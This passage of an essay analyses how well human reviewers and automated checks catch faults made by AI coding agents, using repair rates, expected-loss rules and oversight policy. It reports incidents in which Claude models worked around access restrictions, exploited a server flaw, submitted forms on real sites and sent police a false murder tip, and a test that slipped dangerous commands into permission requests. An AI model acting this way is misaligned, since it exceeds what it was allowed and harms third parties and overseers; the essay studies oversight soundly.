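| Fault rate | Average team: repair rate | Average team: faults left per 1,000 changes | Strong team: repair rate | Strong team: faults left per 1,000 changes |
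|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 30.5 | 90% | 5 |
| 2.5% | 30% | 17.5 | 60% | 10 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 | 40% | 6 |

The average team benefits from every improvement in the agent, but the strong team ends up with twice as many unrepaired faults when the agent makes half as many errors. Even at a fault rate of 1%, the strong team is slightly worse off than at 5%.

The loss falls only if the fault rate shrinks by a larger factor than the unrepaired share, 1 − q, grows. The average team already leaves 61% of faults unrepaired, so that share can grow to at most about 1.6 times its current size. Halving the fault rate would therefore reduce this team's loss even if it stopped reviewing altogether. Complacency is most dangerous in organisations with good reviewers, because their unrepaired share has the most room to grow. The strong team leaves only 10% of faults unrepaired, and that share could grow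 tenfold.

Reviews may no longer be worth the average team's time. At a fault rate of 1%, reviewing 1,000 changes takes about as long as before but leads to only two repairs. An unrepaired fault would then have to lose the team about 108 hours, rather than 11, to justify reviewing every change.

A company is also likely to give a more reliable agent more work. If the average team's agent goes from 1,000 changes with 5% faulty to 5,000 changes with 1% faulty, it still produces 50 faults. At a repair rate of 20%, 40 of them remain, up from 30 before the agent improved.

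Longer tasks can also cancel out the improvement. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on its new tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a company that moved a model with a 27-hour horizon from two-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks would raise its failure rate from about 5% to 50%. Some of those failures would be visible faults, which people find more easily, but a reviewer would also have far more work to check.

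### Where a laboratory estimate does not apply

The 39% repair rate is an average over six short Python tasks that varied widely in difficulty. Participants repaired the error in the gym scheduling function only 8% of the time. If a company's agent mostly makes errors like that one, 46 of the 50 faults would remain rather than 30.

Two thirds of the tasks also began with faulty code, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than most employees have. But one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that a serious task would have deserved more checking. The researchers note that short tasks with planted faults lack the scale and uncertainty of real development.

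An estimate for code does not reliably apply to other kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people respond when a coding agent asks permission to run a command. The 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

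A company that used the 39% from the Python experiment to predict how well its staff decide which commands to approve could therefore be far too optimistic. The 13.6% is also limited, because the testers were not working on their own projects, where a destructive command would have harmed their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check.

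Comparisons between conditions probably carry over better than the rates themselves. If a display helps people find more faults in an experiment, it may well help at work too, even if both rates are lower there. For the level of q, a company needs its own data, and a rough estimate is simple to calculate:

```
q = faults repaired in review
    / (faults repaired in review + faults discovered later)
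```

If reviewers repaired 20 faults and another 30 were found after release, q is about 20/50, or 0.4. This estimate is too high if some faults remain undiscovered, and planting faults in the review queue can help measure the overestimate.

Few organisations collect even the rough figures. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Only 22% said their organisations track defects that get past review, while 30% said they track how much AI output they use, counted in tokens.

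### A rule for each type of action

A company can limit the expected loss from each type of action, say to 40 hours a month, because a single limit on an agent's autonomy would be too strict for some actions and too loose for others. If the expected loss is below the limit without review, the agent may act alone. If it is below the limit only with review, a person has to approve the action. If it is above the limit even with review, the company has to make the action safer or not let the agent do it.

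To be cautious, the calculation should use the lower end of the interval for q and the upper end for e. In the Python experiment, the lower end for q was about 15% when applied to other tasks. If experts examine n randomly chosen runs and find no faults, the true fault rate e could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 runs.

The table applies the rule to the mail-order company, with a fault rate of 5% throughout. The numbers of runs and the costs are invented.

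| Action | Runs per month | Hours lost per unrepaired fault | Monthly loss without review | With review, q = 0.39 | With review, q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing internal notes | 500 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Changing code | 100 | 10 | 50 | 30.5 | 42.5 |
| Merging customer records, faults found after ten weeks | 4 | 300 | 60 | 36.6 | 51 |
| Merging customer records, faults found within five days | 4 | 40 | 8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
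| Emailing every customer | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 61 | 85 |

The agent may edit internal notes without review. Whether it may change code depends on which q the company uses. Review brings the loss below 40 hours if q is the average from the experiment, but not if it is the lower end of the interval. The company could test its own reviewers on more cases. If they repaired 39% of faults, with an interval starting at 30%, the loss would be at most 35 hours and the agent could change code with review.

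*Time to discovery* matters more than review for the merges. The two rows are based on a wrong merge taking 20 hours to fix if it is found at once, plus four hours for each day that orders go to the wrong person. A wrong merge found after ten weeks therefore takes 300 hours to fix, and one found after five days takes 40. Review alone would not have been enough, but the company can let the agent run the script without review if it asks each affected customer to confirm the merge and keeps the old records until they do.

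Nobody can take back a sent email, but sending it to 50 customers and waiting a day before sending the rest would limit the damage from a faulty one. Making an action smaller often helps when the company can't make it reversible.

Expected loss doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare disasters. An average loss of 40 hours a month could come from many small faults or from a 1% chance each month of losing 4,000 hours, which might ruin a small company. The rule therefore also needs a limit on the worst loss any single action could cause, however unlikely that loss is. Deleting the only backup would exceed this limit even for an agent that had never made a mistake.

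#### How long faults can stay hidden

Organisations can easily underestimate the time to discovery, even when they keep complete traces. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around access restrictions, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

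ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police learned of it after another nine days, on 7 October. The police happened to have marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, which prevented the harm that such a long delay could have allowed.

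A trace shortens the time to discovery only if a person or program examines it. In an earlier case that stayed hidden for longer, a Claude model gained access to an outside organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents missed this one because it left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while preparing transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for a second check, and found no other cases as serious.

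The police tip also shows a weakness of rules that list forbidden actions. The instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the use of personal data, but they did not forbid filling in and sending a form. A list of *permitted* actions would have covered this gap, since anything not on the list would have needed approval. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded more broadly, by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

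### Where to put the effort

People who agree on the calculation can still disagree about which part of it to work on. A cautious organisation might let agents do only what reviewers have shown they can check. The best argument for this is that experience won't correct an overly optimistic estimate of q. Faults that nobody notices look the same as good work, so a company with poor reviewers may have an excellent record until the damage becomes obvious. It is also fair to expect those who gain from an agent's autonomy to show that it is safe.

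This approach can exclude work that agents do better than people. If employees make faulty changes 10% of the time and the agent 2% of the time, barring the agent because reviewers catch few of its faults would leave the company with more faults. The company should compare using the agent with what would happen otherwise. As agents take on tasks that would occupy a skilled person for days, a strict version of the rule would also exclude most of the work that makes them valuable.

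Others would rather improve the evidence that reviewers see. In the Python experiment, 34 of the 43 failures happened before the participant had any evidence that revealed the fault. If a better display had supplied that evidence in half of those 34 attempts, and people had then repaired the same share as participants who produced it themselves (26 of 35), the overall repair rate would have risen from 39% to about 57%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who didn't think of the right test may also be worse at interpreting its result. Results for better displays have also been mixed so far. VibeTrace made traces easier to follow, but the new Magentic-UI interface did not help people catch more errors.

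It can also be sensible to accept some errors, as CodeRabbit does with its own software. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review lose that freedom until their record improves. Gill would still want changes to payments, access rules or database structures reviewed by an engineer who owns that part of the system, whoever wrote them.

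Like the rule for types of action, that practice links autonomy to a measured record. It works only if the company classifies changes correctly. The faulty line in the customer-records case is a small edit to a matching rule, and somebody could easily label it low-risk. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Small losses can also add up when they all fall on the same people, who usually had no part in deciding to accept them.

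#### Tests and automated reviewers

The remaining option is to rely less on people and more on software that doesn't get tired. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's test of permission requests. Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic does not report how often either blocked safe commands in this test, so the comparison doesn't show whether auto mode also raises more false alarms. The company still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

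Adding a person to the automated check helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of them (5%). The share of dangerous commands that people catch overall is not a reliable guide to the share they will catch of those that software misses, because some are hard for both to recognise.

Software is worse at finding faults in code than at recognising dangerous commands. *CR-Bench-v2* tested nine automated reviewers on 174 proposed changes to open-source Python projects, each with one known defect. The best reviewer found about a third of the defects. The two systems based on OpenAI's GPT-5 models that reviewed and revised their own comments found nearly half of the severe defects and about a quarter of the moderate ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that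 judged it by the usefulness of its comments would underestimate how many defects it misses.

The researchers conclude that automated reviewers should assist human reviewers and not decide alone what a project accepts. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5.2, which is well behind current models, so the figure of a third is probably too low for today's best systems. The advice to test an automated reviewer on known defects before relying on it applies to any model.

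Even a reviewer that finds a third of the faults can be worth using if it is cheap. Of 50 faults, it would miss 33. If people then repaired 39% of those, 20 would remain, compared with 30 without the reviewer. But the faults it missed would probably be harder, as they were in the test of permission requests, so the real gain would be smaller.

When somebody can state exactly what should be true, an ordinary program is often better than an AI reviewer. In *From Prose to Properties*, a fixed checking program found all 553 faults planted in recorded evidence, while two AI judges with the same evidence found 62% and 58%. For the customer records, a program could stop every merge in which the first names differ. It would stop Jon and John Park as well as Ana and Ben Ruiz, but an employee could look closely at a handful of pairs instead of skimming 212. The program would miss a wrong merge of two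 people who share both a first name and an email address, because it can check only what its author thought of.

Shared blind spots are a particular concern when an agent checks its own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million changes by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. An AI reviewed at least 248,641 of them (8.8%), and in 208,145 of those cases the same product had written and reviewed the change. The study doesn't measure how many faults these reviews found. In the customer-records case, the agent wrote tests that rested on the same assumption as its rule, and a second copy of the agent might well accept that assumption too. Having a different product review the change offers some protection, but two products can run on the same model.

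### How much autonomy people grant now

Users already let agents do a lot without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

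Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments, and people have no reason to interrupt when a fault is silent. The data also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for most individual and team users, so people now grant this autonomy without having to choose it.

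In a broader sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, people appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for the simplest tasks (87%), although complex work gives an agent more opportunities to err. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions itself, and some of them may have been simulated.

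The LeadDev survey suggests that organisations have not settled what their reviews are for. While 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system releases it, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. Only 14% said their organisations have clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and apply them consistently.

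### Whether required oversight makes a system safer

To reduce the risk of automated decisions, laws and company policies often require a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without making them safe. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

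The loss calculation shows how this could happen with agents. Suppose a company would allow an agent only 200 changes a month without review. At a fault rate of 5%, that leaves ten faults. Once every change is reviewed, managers feel safe enough to allow 1,000 changes a month, and 30 faults remain after review. The rate of unrepaired faults has fallen from 5% to 3%, but their number has tripled because the agent makes five times as many changes.

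Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review before it starts using the algorithm. He does not conclude that people should stop overseeing algorithms.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a detailed record of an agent's actions can take the place of accountability when users receive it only after they can no longer prevent the harm. They examined 63 public documents on agent systems, mostly research papers, for ways to control and correct an agent's actions. The documents clearly showed a record of the agent's actions in 37 cases, the points at which somebody could stop the agent in six, and a way to recover from a wrong action in two. The sample is not representative, and companies may have recovery procedures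 that they don't publish, but the counts suggest that developers find it easier to describe what an agent did than how to undo it.

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Ben Ruiz needs somebody who will listen to his complaint and has the authority to restore his record, and that person is useful even if they catch few errors. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for the outcome, but it doesn't justify telling customers that a person has checked every merge.

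Another reply is that people may do badly because companies ask them the wrong questions. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a fault in it. Still, the difference suggests that people exercise more judgement over a few meaningful decisions than over hundreds of small ones. Green's argument would then count more against badly designed oversight than against oversight in general, though a company would still have to test its better design.

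European law gives some support to a third reply, that a rule can require effective oversight and not just someone's presence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. An agent that merges a shop's customer records would normally fall outside the requirement.

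Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or repair rate, so a provider could supply a stop button and a clear display without showing that reviewers ever use them at the right time. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm each match separately. If each of them caught 39% of errors independently, together they would catch 63%. But they would probably miss many of the same difficult cases, and only a test with known errors could show how many more the second person catches.
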